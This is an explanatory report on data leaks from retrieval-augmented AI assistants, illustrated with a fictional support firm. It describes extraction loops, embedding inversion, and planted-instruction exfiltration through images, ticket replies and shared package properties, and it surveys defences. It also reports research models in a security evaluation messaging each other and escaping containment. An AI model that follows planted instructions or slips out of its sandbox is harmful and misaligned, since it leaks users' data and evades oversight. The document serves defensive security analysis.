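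The model then combines the chunks into one answer. It might tell Dana that exports fail when the bank's certificate has expired and that she should contact Northgate Bank for a new one. The certificate advice comes from the manual and the bank's name comes from Birch's notes, but the answer may cite only the manual, or nothing. Dana has no reason to connect Northgate with a chain of dental clinics she has never heard of. If she knows Alder banks elsewhere, she will probably assume the model made up the name.

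Often the answer contains little or nothing from the forbidden chunk. Thornton gave leaked contexts to several models from 2024 and 2025 and used a judge model to look for traces of them in the answers. On the generated documents, leaked names entered the answers at a rate of 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. The rate for leaked facts was at most 0.072 in any test. These figures are rough, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers to the generated documents. Still, a security team that read only the answers would probably miss many leaks, even though the forbidden text would remain in the context and in any log of the full request.

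### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft dealt with a different kind of fault in January and February 2026, under the reference CW1226324. Companies can label emails "confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with marked content, to stop Copilot from processing them. This use of DLP was fairly new; itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025) gives its planned release as June to September 2025. A code error made Copilot Chat ignore the rule in the Sent Items and Drafts folders and summarise the labelled emails there.

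*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work. Its author sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of the label. So even when the rule works, Copilot may reveal that a matching email exists. The fault had affected the author's organisation, though the author didn't notice at first.

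Press reports date the discovery of the fault to 21 January. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* adds that customers reported it that day, so it had probably started earlier. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but did not disclose how many organisations the fault had affected, according to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*. Microsoft classed the incident as an advisory, a category that usually indicates limited scope or impact.

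Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The published details support this, since the user had written the emails and they were in the user's own folders. Nothing suggests that *access control*, which determines who may read a document, failed here.

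The fault involved a *usage label*, which determines what software may do with a document, regardless of who asks. A company might use one to keep legal advice out of an AI system, even when the lawyer who wrote it asks. Microsoft also said its data protection policies had "remained intact". The customers' settings may well have stayed in place, but Copilot Chat did not apply them to the two folders, so customers who had set the rule did not get its protection.

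A failed usage label can still lead to wider disclosure, for example if the user pastes a summary into a document for colleagues who were never allowed to read the original. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that the fault didn't affect the inbox, but that the sent emails presumably included whole threads, and so messages from other people.

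Usage labels also depend on every program that handles the document. In an undated notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, Microsoft announced that the Copilot rule would in future cover Office files on a user's device as well as those in Microsoft's online storage. Until then, the same label could have different effects depending on where someone saved the file.

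Corvane would have to respond differently to the two kinds of failure. If its assistant summarised one of Dana's letters that Alder had barred from AI processing, Alder would need to know where the summary and any copies had gone. If the assistant showed Dana Birch's setup notes, Corvane would have to tell Birch that another client had received its data.

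## Rebuilding a document collection from answers and stored vectors

A permission check decides whether a user may read a chunk, but doesn't limit how many chunks the user reads in total. Suppose a rival software firm opens a trial account with Corvane. Anyone with an account may ask about export faults, and the answers draw on troubleshooting notes that Corvane's engineers wrote over several years. The rival has no right to take all the notes and build its own assistant from them, but it can try to collect them one answer at a time, and every request will pass the check.

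### The extraction loop

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, divide a typical extraction query into two parts. One part steers the search towards a subject, and the other tells the model to repeat what the search returned. The attacker's software then works in a loop:

1. It sends a first question on the product's general subject.
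2. The application retrieves k chunks, and the answer reveals some of their text.
3. The software saves the new text and discards passages it already holds.
4. It uses the new text to write a question about a part of the collection it hasn't seen.
5. It stops when it reaches its query limit or the answers bring nothing new.

With Corvane, an answer about failed exports might mention an expired bank certificate. The next question would be how to renew certificates, and that answer might mention the file server's settings.

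If D is the collection and Dₖ(qₜ) the set of chunks retrieved for query t, the attacker's coverage after B queries is

|Dₖ(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Dₖ(q_B)| / |D| ≤ B·k / |D|

The upper limit applies only if no two queries retrieve the same chunk. For 1,000 chunks and k = 10, 100 perfectly chosen queries would retrieve the whole collection. Real queries overlap, so most research on these attacks is about reducing the overlap.

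### Copying word for word

The early attacks used queries written in advance. According to *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), *The Good and the Bad* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) took passages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Zhenting Qi and colleagues, 2024) took questions from WikiQA, a public collection of questions. Both added a command to repeat the retrieved text. Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on about 500,000 Enron emails and 200,000 medical conversations, with two items retrieved per query and models such as GPT-3.5. Because the queries took no account of earlier answers, attacks of this kind often retrieved the same chunks again.

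RAG-Thief, also from 2024, gives a stolen passage to a second language model, which writes a likely continuation that becomes the next query. SNAPRAG swaps tokens in a stolen passage instead of using a second language model. It then uses its own embedding model to check how far each altered version is from the text already seen, and sends the most distant versions first. It recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within a fixed number of queries, and recovered half a collection with as little as a seventh of the queries that earlier attacks used.

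Word-for-word copying works only if the model follows the command to copy. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reproduced retrieved text more faithfully than two small open models, probably because they follow instructions better. Yet in another test, described below, RAG-Thief extracted nothing from GPT-4o-mini. The wording of the command may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions often triggered a refusal, while detailed copying instructions worked best.

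### Questions that look ordinary

An attacker can also ask ordinary questions without an extraction command. IKEA, an attack from 2025, picks topics related to the collection, asks about them, and moves towards topics that produced useful answers. The attacker gets paraphrases instead of exact text, but filters for extraction commands don't detect the questions.

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2026) presents RAGCrawler, which plans its questions with a knowledge graph built from the answers so far. If the graph contains fixes for two software faults but none for a third, RAGCrawler asks how to fix the third. The paper proves that an attacker who always chose the query with the largest expected gain would cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy could expect to cover. A real attacker can't calculate that gain, so RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth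 of its graph, and the guarantee therefore doesn't apply to RAGCrawler.

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each of four collections and allowed each attack 1,000 queries, with ten documents retrieved per query. These are the results for an application running Llama 3.1 8B:

| Collection | Coverage by RAG-Thief | Coverage by IKEA | Coverage by RAGCrawler | Queries RAGCrawler needed for 70% |
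|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) | 13% | 16% | 49% | 4,040 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 5% | 51% | 66% | 1,163 |
| NFCorpus (consumer health) | 6% | 50% | 80% | 595 |
| HealthCareMagic (patients' questions and replies) | 36% | 69% | 81% | 568 |

Across the four models tested, RAGCrawler averaged 66.8%, IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%. The other three models were Command-R 7B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, so none was a 2026 flagship.

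Coverage overstates how much the attacker obtains, because it counts a document as soon as the search selects it and the application gives an answer, even if the answer uses none of the document's text. To test how useful the stolen material was, Yao and colleagues built a copy of the assistant from it and asked the copy questions about the sampled documents. The copy built with RAGCrawler answered 38% of the questions on TREC-COVID, 38% on SciDocs and 53% on NFCorpus, and declined the rest. IKEA had covered 51% of SciDocs, but the copy built with it answered only 2% of the questions. A rival who did this to Corvane would get a much worse assistant than the original, but the whole attack would cost only about $20 at the price Yao and colleagues quote for a commercial search service, $20 per 1,000 requests.

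The samples were also small. The full HealthCareMagic collection has about 100,000 conversations, so 1,000 queries that each retrieve ten could cover at most 10% of it.

### Asking only whether a document is there

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular document is in the collection. The attacker must already have the document or know a good deal about it, and learns only whether it is there. Even that can be harmful, because a patient whose letter is in a cancer clinic's index has probably been treated there.

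Xu and colleagues list several methods. S²MIA compares the candidate document with the text the application generates. IA, a stealthier method from 2025, asks ordinary questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. Suppose an application answers 90% of such questions correctly when it has the document, and 30% without it, from general knowledge or similar files. If it gets eight out of ten right, the evidence favours the document's presence by

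(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) ≈ 134 to 1

assuming the answers are independent. An attacker who started out 50% sure would now be over 99% sure. One who was testing a long list of names, of which 1% were in the index, would be only about 57% sure of this one. The percentages are invented, but they show why a few harmless-looking questions can settle the matter for one suspected document and still produce many false alarms across a long list.

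Bodea and colleagues add that retrieval can increase the risk by producing answers tied to unique records. S-RAG, another method in Xu and colleagues' survey, uses the same technique protectively, letting people check whether a company has put their personal data into its index.

### Defences against repeated questions

*Query limits* can be worked out from the coverage formula. If Corvane's index holds 50,000 chunks and each question retrieves three, a rival needs at least 16,667 questions to retrieve them all. At a limit of 100 questions a day, that takes 167 days with one account or 17 days with ten. Real attacks need more queries than the minimum. When each query retrieves ten documents, covering 70% of a 1,000-document collection takes at least 70 queries, and RAGCrawler needed between 8 and 58 times as many. A limit of 100 a day would hardly ever affect Dana, but it protects only against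 copying the collection in bulk, since a rival who wants one price list may need just five questions.

*A minimum similarity* makes the application ignore chunks that match the question poorly. It couldn't keep Birch's notes away from Dana, but it works better here, because many extraction queries are odd strings of words that resemble nothing in the collection. Qi and colleagues measured how many chunks in every 100 retrieved were new to the attacker, averaged over four collections:

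| Attack | How it chooses queries | No defence | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Optimises tokens to land far from text already seen | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| RandomEmb | Optimises tokens to match randomly chosen embeddings | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| CopyBreak | Alternates between new subjects and continuations of stolen text | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Asks ordinary questions | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| RandomToken | Strings random tokens together | 20.3 | 11.2 |
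| RandomText | Has a language model write random sentences | 11.7 | 6.0 |

IKEA's score rises, although it may have extracted fewer new chunks. The score is the share of retrieved chunks that are new, and the defence reduces the total number retrieved. When Qi and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.5 or 0.7, nearly all the attacks stopped retrieving anything, but the application also missed many chunks that legitimate users needed.

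DGEA did well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the application, whereas IKEA and CopyBreak did about as well with a different one.

*Query screening* uses a language model to reject questions that look like extraction attempts. It stopped most attack queries in the benchmark, except IKEA's. Coşğun and colleagues tested a defence that checks both questions and answers, but SNAPRAG was still the most successful attack on four of the five protected applications, with extraction rates of 50.7% to 96.3%.

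*Summaries and overlap filters* act on the answer. Qi and colleagues told the model to summarise the retrieved text and include only what the question required. On a collection of Vietnamese medical questions, the word overlap between answers and retrieved text fell from 100 to 4 out of 100 for the random-token attack, and from 99 to 13 for DGEA. On a Chinese collection, the overlap fell only from 61 to 36 and from 53 to 21 for the same attacks. Summaries don't suit users who need the exact wording of a contract clause, and they can still contain the one figure the attacker wanted. IKEA's overlap was below 2 on both collections even without a defence, so a filter that blocks copied passages would have caught almost nothing.

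All these defences except query limits check one question or answer at a time, while the loop extracts the collection over hundreds. Of the 56 papers on defences in Xu and colleagues' survey, only two address repeated or adaptive extraction.

### Differential privacy

One of those two papers relies on *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single document can influence the output. An application adds randomness to its output so that, for any two collections D and D′ differing in one document, and any set of outputs S,

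Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output from D′ is in S]

A small ε means the output looks almost the same with or without the document. This limits membership inference, because the attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an attacker who was 50% sure that a letter was in the index can become at most 73% sure.

The guarantee weakens with each answer because the values of ε add up. After 20 answers at ε = 1 each, the total is 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, which gives no meaningful protection. The application must therefore use a much smaller ε per answer, which means more randomness, or stop answering. DP-SynRAG avoids this by generating an artificial collection from the real one. This uses the privacy budget once, and users can then query the artificial collection any number of times.

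Other methods in the survey add randomness to words or names, to the choice of chunks, or to the generation of the answer. Xu and colleagues report that confidentiality controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality, but the studies measure leakage in units too different for a proper comparison.

Part of the loss of usefulness follows from the definition of differential privacy. If only one document names Alder's file server, the application must be nearly as likely to give Dana that name without the document as with it, so it can't reliably answer her question. Differential privacy suits questions that many documents help to answer, such as what usually causes failed exports, but many people use a search assistant for questions that only one or a few documents can answer.

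### Turning stolen vectors back into text

An attacker may also obtain the vector store, for example from a stolen backup. If the store keeps each chunk's text next to its embedding, the attacker can read the text directly. If it keeps only the embeddings, the attacker can use *embedding inversion* to turn them back into text, which some organisations assume is impossible when they choose to store only embeddings.

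The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe how it works:

1. A model called the inverter reads the stolen embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a better guess.
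4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings stop getting closer.

If the original sentence were "Birch Dental banks with Northgate", the first guess might be "The dentist's bank is in Northfield". The guess's embedding would be close to the stolen one but not equal to it, and the corrector would have learned from millions of examples which changes to the text tend to reduce such a difference.

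Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting. Elaasar and Lopes tested two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base, on English texts of 60 to 80 characters. They used 800 texts of each kind and allowed up to five corrections. The table shows the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
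|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General requests | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of the general requests | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are not evidence that newer embeddings are safer than those of 2023, because the texts differ and the new tests used a simpler search for the best guess. They are also weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a real index. A text of 80 characters has about a dozen words, while a chunk may have several hundred, and the attack was trained on passages of no more than 128 tokens.

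Some of the attack's success may come from guessing common phrases. Many health-related requests probably begin with something like "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can supply without the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the embedding, so the size of this effect is unknown. They also didn't count how often the attack recovered names and numbers, which a thief would usually want. Most reconstructions of ordinary prose were close to the original in meaning, but a reconstruction that named the wrong bank would also score well on that measure.

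The attacker needs to know which embedding model the victim used and be able to run it. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model. Training the two attack models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five GPUs, and the attacker could then reuse them against any store built with the same embedding model.

Later methods translate between embedding models so that the attacker doesn't have to train a new inverter for each one. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two such methods, ALGEN and Zero2Text. ALGEN trains an inverter for the attacker's own embedding model, then learns a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's. It needs only a few leaked embeddings. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs of text and embedding. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker obtains the victim model's embeddings for some of them, then picks the best candidates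 using a conversion that improves with each query. Both methods query the victim's embedding model, and every attack listed in *Embedding Inference Attack* requires either that access or leaked pairs.

A private embedding model therefore makes inversion harder, but perhaps not impossible. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack designed to transfer to models the attacker can't query directly. A Corvane client that stole the store could also find the embeddings of files it had uploaded and match them with the original text to get pairs.

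### Disguising the vectors

Vector stores can encrypt their files, which protects the data if a disk is stolen. But ordinary search needs unencrypted vectors, so anyone who controls the running database can still read them. Researchers have looked for ways to disguise embeddings without breaking search.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains why the owner can't disguise embeddings by multiplying them all by a secret number. If the number is 7, Dana's question (4, 3, 0) becomes (28, 21, 0). Dividing either vector by its own length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), so the disguise can be removed without knowing the number. A common alternative is to add random noise, which makes the text harder to recover but can also make the search less accurate.

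Other schemes give each tenant a secret *rotation*, which turns all of that tenant's embeddings in the same way. A trusted server holds the rotations and applies them to documents and questions before they reach the database. Suppose Alder's rotation turns (x, y, z) into (z, −x, y). Dana's question becomes (0, −4, 3), and Alder's setup notes change from (2, 1, 2) to (2, −2, 1). Their similarity is still 11/15, or 0.73. Birch's rotation turns (x, y, z) into (x, z, −y), so its setup notes change from (8, 4, 1) to (8, 1, −4). Their similarity to Dana's question drops from 0.98 to −0.36, and the notes fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom. With hundreds of dimensions and random rotations, similarities between different tenants' embeddings stay close to zero.

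A scheme can also add an *anchor*, extra numbers that all of one tenant's vectors share. If each anchor has length M and different tenants' anchors are at right angles, two vectors from the same tenant have a similarity of at least (M² − 1)/(M² + 1), and two from different tenants have a similarity of at most 1/(M² + 1). When M² is above 2, all of Alder's documents therefore rank above all of Birch's for a query from Alder, regardless of content.

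Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three published schemes of this type and a combination of two of them. On 3,600 medical documents divided among nine access policies, an unprotected search returned forbidden chunks for every query, and about 86% of all the chunks it returned were forbidden. With any of the schemes, the search returned no forbidden chunks, and it still returned at least 91% of the chunks that it would have ranked in the top ten without the disguise. One scheme found only 2% of the relevant documents when the database used a different measure of similarity from the one the scheme's settings assumed.

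So the schemes separate tenants well, but they don't keep the embeddings secret. In the three-dimensional example, anyone who has three of Alder's original embeddings paired with their disguised versions can usually solve a set of equations to find the rotation, then reverse it for every other vector Alder has stored. Nouyep and colleagues did the same with embeddings of 384 to 1,024 numbers, using only 200 to 400 pairs. Larger embeddings didn't require many more pairs, because most of the variation between texts lies in a few hundred directions. Noise made the recovered embeddings less exact but didn't increase the number of pairs needed.

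An attacker who recovers an embedding still has to convert it to text. Nouyep and colleagues didn't try to reconstruct sentences, and judged success by whether a search with the estimated rotation returned at least eight of the correct top ten results. But their tests used public embedding models, so an attacker could apply an inversion method to the recovered embeddings, subject to the usual limits on length and accuracy.

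Getting the pairs is the hard part for the attacker. The paper assumes that a user colludes with the company hosting the database, which would be unusual. One scheme makes it easier by using the same rotation for every tenant, with a separate anchor for each. A Birch employee could learn the rotation from Birch's own files, and one pair from Alder would reveal Alder's anchor. The attacker could then also write disguised queries that retrieve Alder's documents, provided the database accepted queries that hadn't come through the trusted server. Writing such queries took 500 to 1,800 pairs with the schemes that give each tenant a secret rotation.

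The hosting company can group the disguised vectors by policy without any pairs. When Nouyep and colleagues ran a standard clustering program on these vectors, the clusters matched the nine policies almost perfectly. The same program found no such pattern in the undisguised vectors. Shared rotations and anchors make one tenant's vectors resemble each other, so the hosting company could count each tenant's documents and notice when a tenant suddenly added a thousand.

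Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate every query. They also suggest that changing the rotations periodically may limit how many pairs an attacker can collect for each one. If the embeddings must stay secret, they consider cryptographic search better than rotations alone.

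## Planted instructions that send out another user's data

An outsider with no account at Corvane and no copy of its database may still obtain Alder's data, by getting Dana's own assistant to fetch it and pass it on. Suppose Corvane has corrected the faults described so far. The ticket lookup takes the client's name from Dana's login, and every search has a tenant filter. The attack could still work like this:

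1. The outsider writes to Corvane's support address, posing as a member of Alder's staff, and Corvane's software files the email as an Alder ticket. Part of the text is an instruction to any AI model that reads it.
2. A few days later, Dana asks about a failed export. The lookup tool returns this ticket along with the genuine ones.
3. The model follows the planted instruction and searches Alder's tickets and files for bank details.
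4. It answers Dana's question and adds an image, whose web address contains the bank details.
5. Dana's browser automatically requests the image. The address leads to the outsider's server, which records the request and the bank details in it.

Dana sees a normal answer, perhaps with the symbol for a broken image.

### Authorised reads and a wrong recipient

Corvane's software lets Dana's assistant open an item whenever Dana is allowed to read it. She is allowed to read every ticket and file in this example, so every read passes the permission check. The outsider has no such permission, but never asks Corvane's software for anything. The bank details are sent out in an image request, and no part of the application checks whether the recipient of that request is allowed to read the item they came from.

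Planted text in effect gains the user's permissions. The United Nations University describes a demonstration against Copilot in which a running prompt had the same permissions as anything the user typed. The researchers got Copilot to extract whole emails from linked accounts, including passwords that people had forwarded to themselves or colleagues. The data then went to an outside server, disguised as routine browser traffic.

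Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work and support tickets, promised that its connection to AI models would work "while keeping data secure and within permissioned boundaries" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A product can keep every read within those boundaries and still leak data. Narrower permissions would reduce what an attacker gets from one session, but an assistant that answers questions about Dana's invoices has to be able to read them.

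### Three conditions

The attack needs private data within the model's reach, untrusted text in the context, and an exfiltration channel. Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them stops the theft:

- If the assistant can read only Corvane's public manuals, the outsider's instruction can't make it send anything secret.
- If no text from outsiders enters the context, the outsider can't give the model an instruction.
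- If there is no channel, the model may still put the bank details in its answer, but only Dana sees them, and she is entitled to.

Corvane can't easily give up the private data or the untrusted text. A support assistant is of little use without access to the client's tickets, and anyone who can send an email can write a ticket. The channel is therefore the most practical condition to remove. Even with it closed, the outsider's ticket could still make the model give Dana a false answer or change a record.

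The conditions also don't have to hold in the same session. UNU reports that when a user asked Copilot for a summary, hidden instructions in a web page could make it save the attacker's directions in its memory. The application then loads those directions into later sessions, where the user may not open anything suspicious. Corvane would therefore have to treat a memory as untrusted if the assistant wrote it after reading an outsider's ticket.

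### Five cases

Researchers have shown variants of this attack in several large products. Slack (2024) briefly described a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant in its workplace chat service. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Willison discusses one that the security firm Cato Networks carried out on Atlassian's ticket system. In AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni describes his test of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal requests. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) covers the most recent case, which Check Point found in ChatGPT.

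| Product | Source of the planted text | Data at risk | Way out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Someone with an account in the same workspace | "Certain data", in Slack's words | Phishing the user | Patch on the day the researcher published |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An email from outside | Sensitive data in the victim's Copilot session | An image that loaded automatically through a Microsoft service | Patch before publication |
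| Atlassian, 2025 | A support ticket from outside | Internal data open to the employee using the AI | A reply on the attacker's own ticket | Unclear to Willison in June 2025 |
| ServiceNow, late 2025 | A support ticket | Other people's tickets and customer records | An email sent by another agent | "As designed"; new documentation and a warning to customers |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | A pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT | Gmail, in the demonstration | Metadata in an internal service | OpenAI shut down the service |

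Slack said the attack was possible only "under very limited and specific circumstances". The attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace, but a large company's workspace may include thousands of employees and contractors, who aren't supposed to read one another's private messages. Slack didn't explain in its statement how the data would have left, though the word "phish" suggests that the victim had to do something, such as follow a link.

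EchoLeak worked without the user clicking anything. Aim Labs, the security team that found the flaw, got past three Microsoft defences. The first was a classifier meant to detect planted instructions, which missed the ones in the email. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The last defence was a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams address was. The browser contacted that address, and the Teams service then fetched the attacker's address, which sent the data to the attacker.

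In the Atlassian case, an outsider submitted a support ticket containing planted instructions. When an employee asked an AI model to work on the ticket, the model followed the instructions with the employee's permissions. It could then post internal data as a reply to the ticket, where the outsider could read it, so the attacker didn't need a link or an image. A filter that looked for strange destinations would not have flagged the reply, because replying to the person who opened a ticket is normal in a support system.

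ServiceNow divides work among specialised agents. One might read a ticket, another look up customer records and a third send email. Costello planted an instruction in a ticket, and the agent that read it called on the others to collect the data and send it out. An agent that only sorts tickets has neither valuable data nor a way to send it, but it can call agents that have both, so a company has to check for the three conditions across all the agents that can call one another. The agents also work with the rights of the person who started them, who is often an administrator, according to AdExchanger.

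ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of letting agents call each other, but the feature was still on by default when AdExchanger published its article. ServiceNow quickly fixed another of AppOmni's findings, BodySnatcher, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing their email address. BodySnatcher involved a failure to check identity, whereas in the planted-ticket attack every agent acted within its permissions, and ServiceNow could have prevented it only by restricting a feature it sells. Costello thinks customers should at least have to switch the feature on themselves. That seems right, since customers who never read the documentation don't know they have a choice.

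### Check Point's "coerced insider"

Alexey Bukhteyev's report on the ChatGPT case, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, appeared on 8 September 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Research* page. The flaw was in the part of ChatGPT that runs code. When a task requires a program, such as one that draws a chart from a spreadsheet, ChatGPT starts a *container*, a closed-off computing environment with its own files. A container had no direct internet access and couldn't connect to other accounts' containers.

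However, programs often need ready-made packages of code, so OpenAI let every container reach one internal service that supplied them, a copy of a product called Artifactory. Artifactory also lets programs attach properties to packages, each with a name and a value. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container allowed it to change some of these properties as well as read them. One account's container could write a value, and another's could read it moments later. If the data was too long for one property, the researchers split it over several, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

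By itself, this only gave two cooperating accounts a way to exchange messages. To steal data, the attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session. Check Point named three ways to do so. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured) with the instruction in its settings. The attack then went as follows:

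1. The attacker, working from an ordinary ChatGPT account, wrote a command into the shared properties.
2. The victim sent ChatGPT an ordinary message.
3. ChatGPT answered it. Following the planted instruction, it also read the command from the shared properties.
4. It carried out the command with the victim's permissions. In the demonstration, it fetched email data from the victim's Gmail account.
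5. It wrote the result into the shared properties, and the attacker's session collected it.

The planted instruction told ChatGPT where to look for commands, so the attacker didn't have to specify in advance what to steal. The attacker also didn't need a stolen password or a server to receive the data. Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider", because it already has legitimate access and the attacker only has to misdirect it.

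The answer text didn't mention the hidden task, but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer. By then ChatGPT had already read the mail, so the label could alert an attentive user but couldn't prevent the theft.

IlSoftware.it stresses that the attacker couldn't read the mail of any ChatGPT account they chose, because the planted instruction first had to reach the victim's session. The attack could then expose the conversation and any files in the container. If the victim had linked Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub, it might also have exposed data from those, subject to the permissions and controls on each.

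OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory service involved, and the channel was already closed when Check Point completed its report. The fix left the private data and the untrusted text in place. The channel was the second unexpected route out of these containers that Check Point had published in 2026. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path from the code environment to the public internet, through which a single malicious prompt could send out a user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI had tried to isolate the containers, but both times data could get out through something they needed or could reach.

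OpenAI's own experimental agents had also used Artifactory to communicate. According to IlSoftware.it, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that research models in a security evaluation had left messages for each other in files on an internal package service. They later got the service to make internet requests for them, and their activity eventually reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident involved different vulnerabilities, and nobody had planted an instruction, but it suggests that finding this channel doesn't take a determined security researcher.

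### Demonstrations and known abuse

All five cases come from researchers, and none of the accounts cited here reports that a criminal used the flaw. Slack found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. *EchoLeak* cites analyses from June 2025 that found no use of the attack outside the research.

The same applies to two further demonstrations by Radware. In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research agent followed instructions written in tiny or white-on-white text in an email and sent data from the user's Gmail inbox to an outside server. In ZombieAgent, a similar email made ChatGPT send data through OpenAI's own servers before the user saw the content, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

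The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has had data stolen this way. Corvane's log would show Dana's account reading Alder's tickets, which it does every day. With ZombieAgent, the data never passed through the company's own network, so a company that monitored only that network would not see it leave. Flaws can also stay open after a researcher finds them. Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it during those six or seven weeks.

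A successful demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it would. Models ignore many planted instructions. In Li and colleagues' chatbot test, the injection usually failed unless the attacker had first extracted the system prompt. The firms behind these demonstrations also sell security products, so they have reason to publish the attempts that worked.

### Blocking links and images

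A filter that looks for planted instructions only makes an attack less likely to succeed, because an outsider can keep sending differently worded tickets until one gets through. eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Defences on the channel start from the assumption that some planted text will get through and that the model will follow it.

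The simplest one is for Corvane's chat window to display no images and to show web addresses as plain text that nobody can click. This takes little away from an assistant that answers questions about invoices. If Corvane wants screenshots from its manual in the answers, the model can write a screenshot's number and the application can insert the image from its own files, so the model never writes an address.

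Allowing any address on an approved site is riskier, as EchoLeak showed. An approved site is safe only if it doesn't forward requests and outsiders can't read its records. Even a fixed set of images can carry data if the attacker can see which ones the browser requests. If the model can choose among 1,000 images, each choice can encode three digits, so three images are enough for an eight-digit account number.

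The block has to cover every route, not just the chat window. A web search tool sends its search terms to another company. Some chat programs automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an assistant that posts to a team's channel could trigger a request without anyone clicking. In Check Point's demonstration, the data never appeared in the visible answer, and the useful restriction would have been to give the containers credentials that could only read packages.

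### Fixed recipients

Some assistants have to send messages. If Dana asks for the export report by email, Corvane's server can take the address from her account and let the model write only the body. A planted instruction can then change the email's text but not its recipient, so the outsider gains nothing unless they can read Dana's mail.

The rule fails if the fixed recipient is the attacker. In the Atlassian case, a reply always goes to the ticket it answers, which makes the destination as fixed as it could be, and the outsider had opened that ticket. Corvane's server would have to check whether the recipient may read the material, using the same R(d) as before. If the model has drawn on items d₁, …, dₙ, the reply may go to recipient r only if

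r ∈ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply from a page of the public manual and a ticket that only Alder's staff and Corvane's engineers may read. Dana and the engineers may read both sources, so they may receive the reply. The outsider may read only the manual, so the server blocks the reply from going to them.

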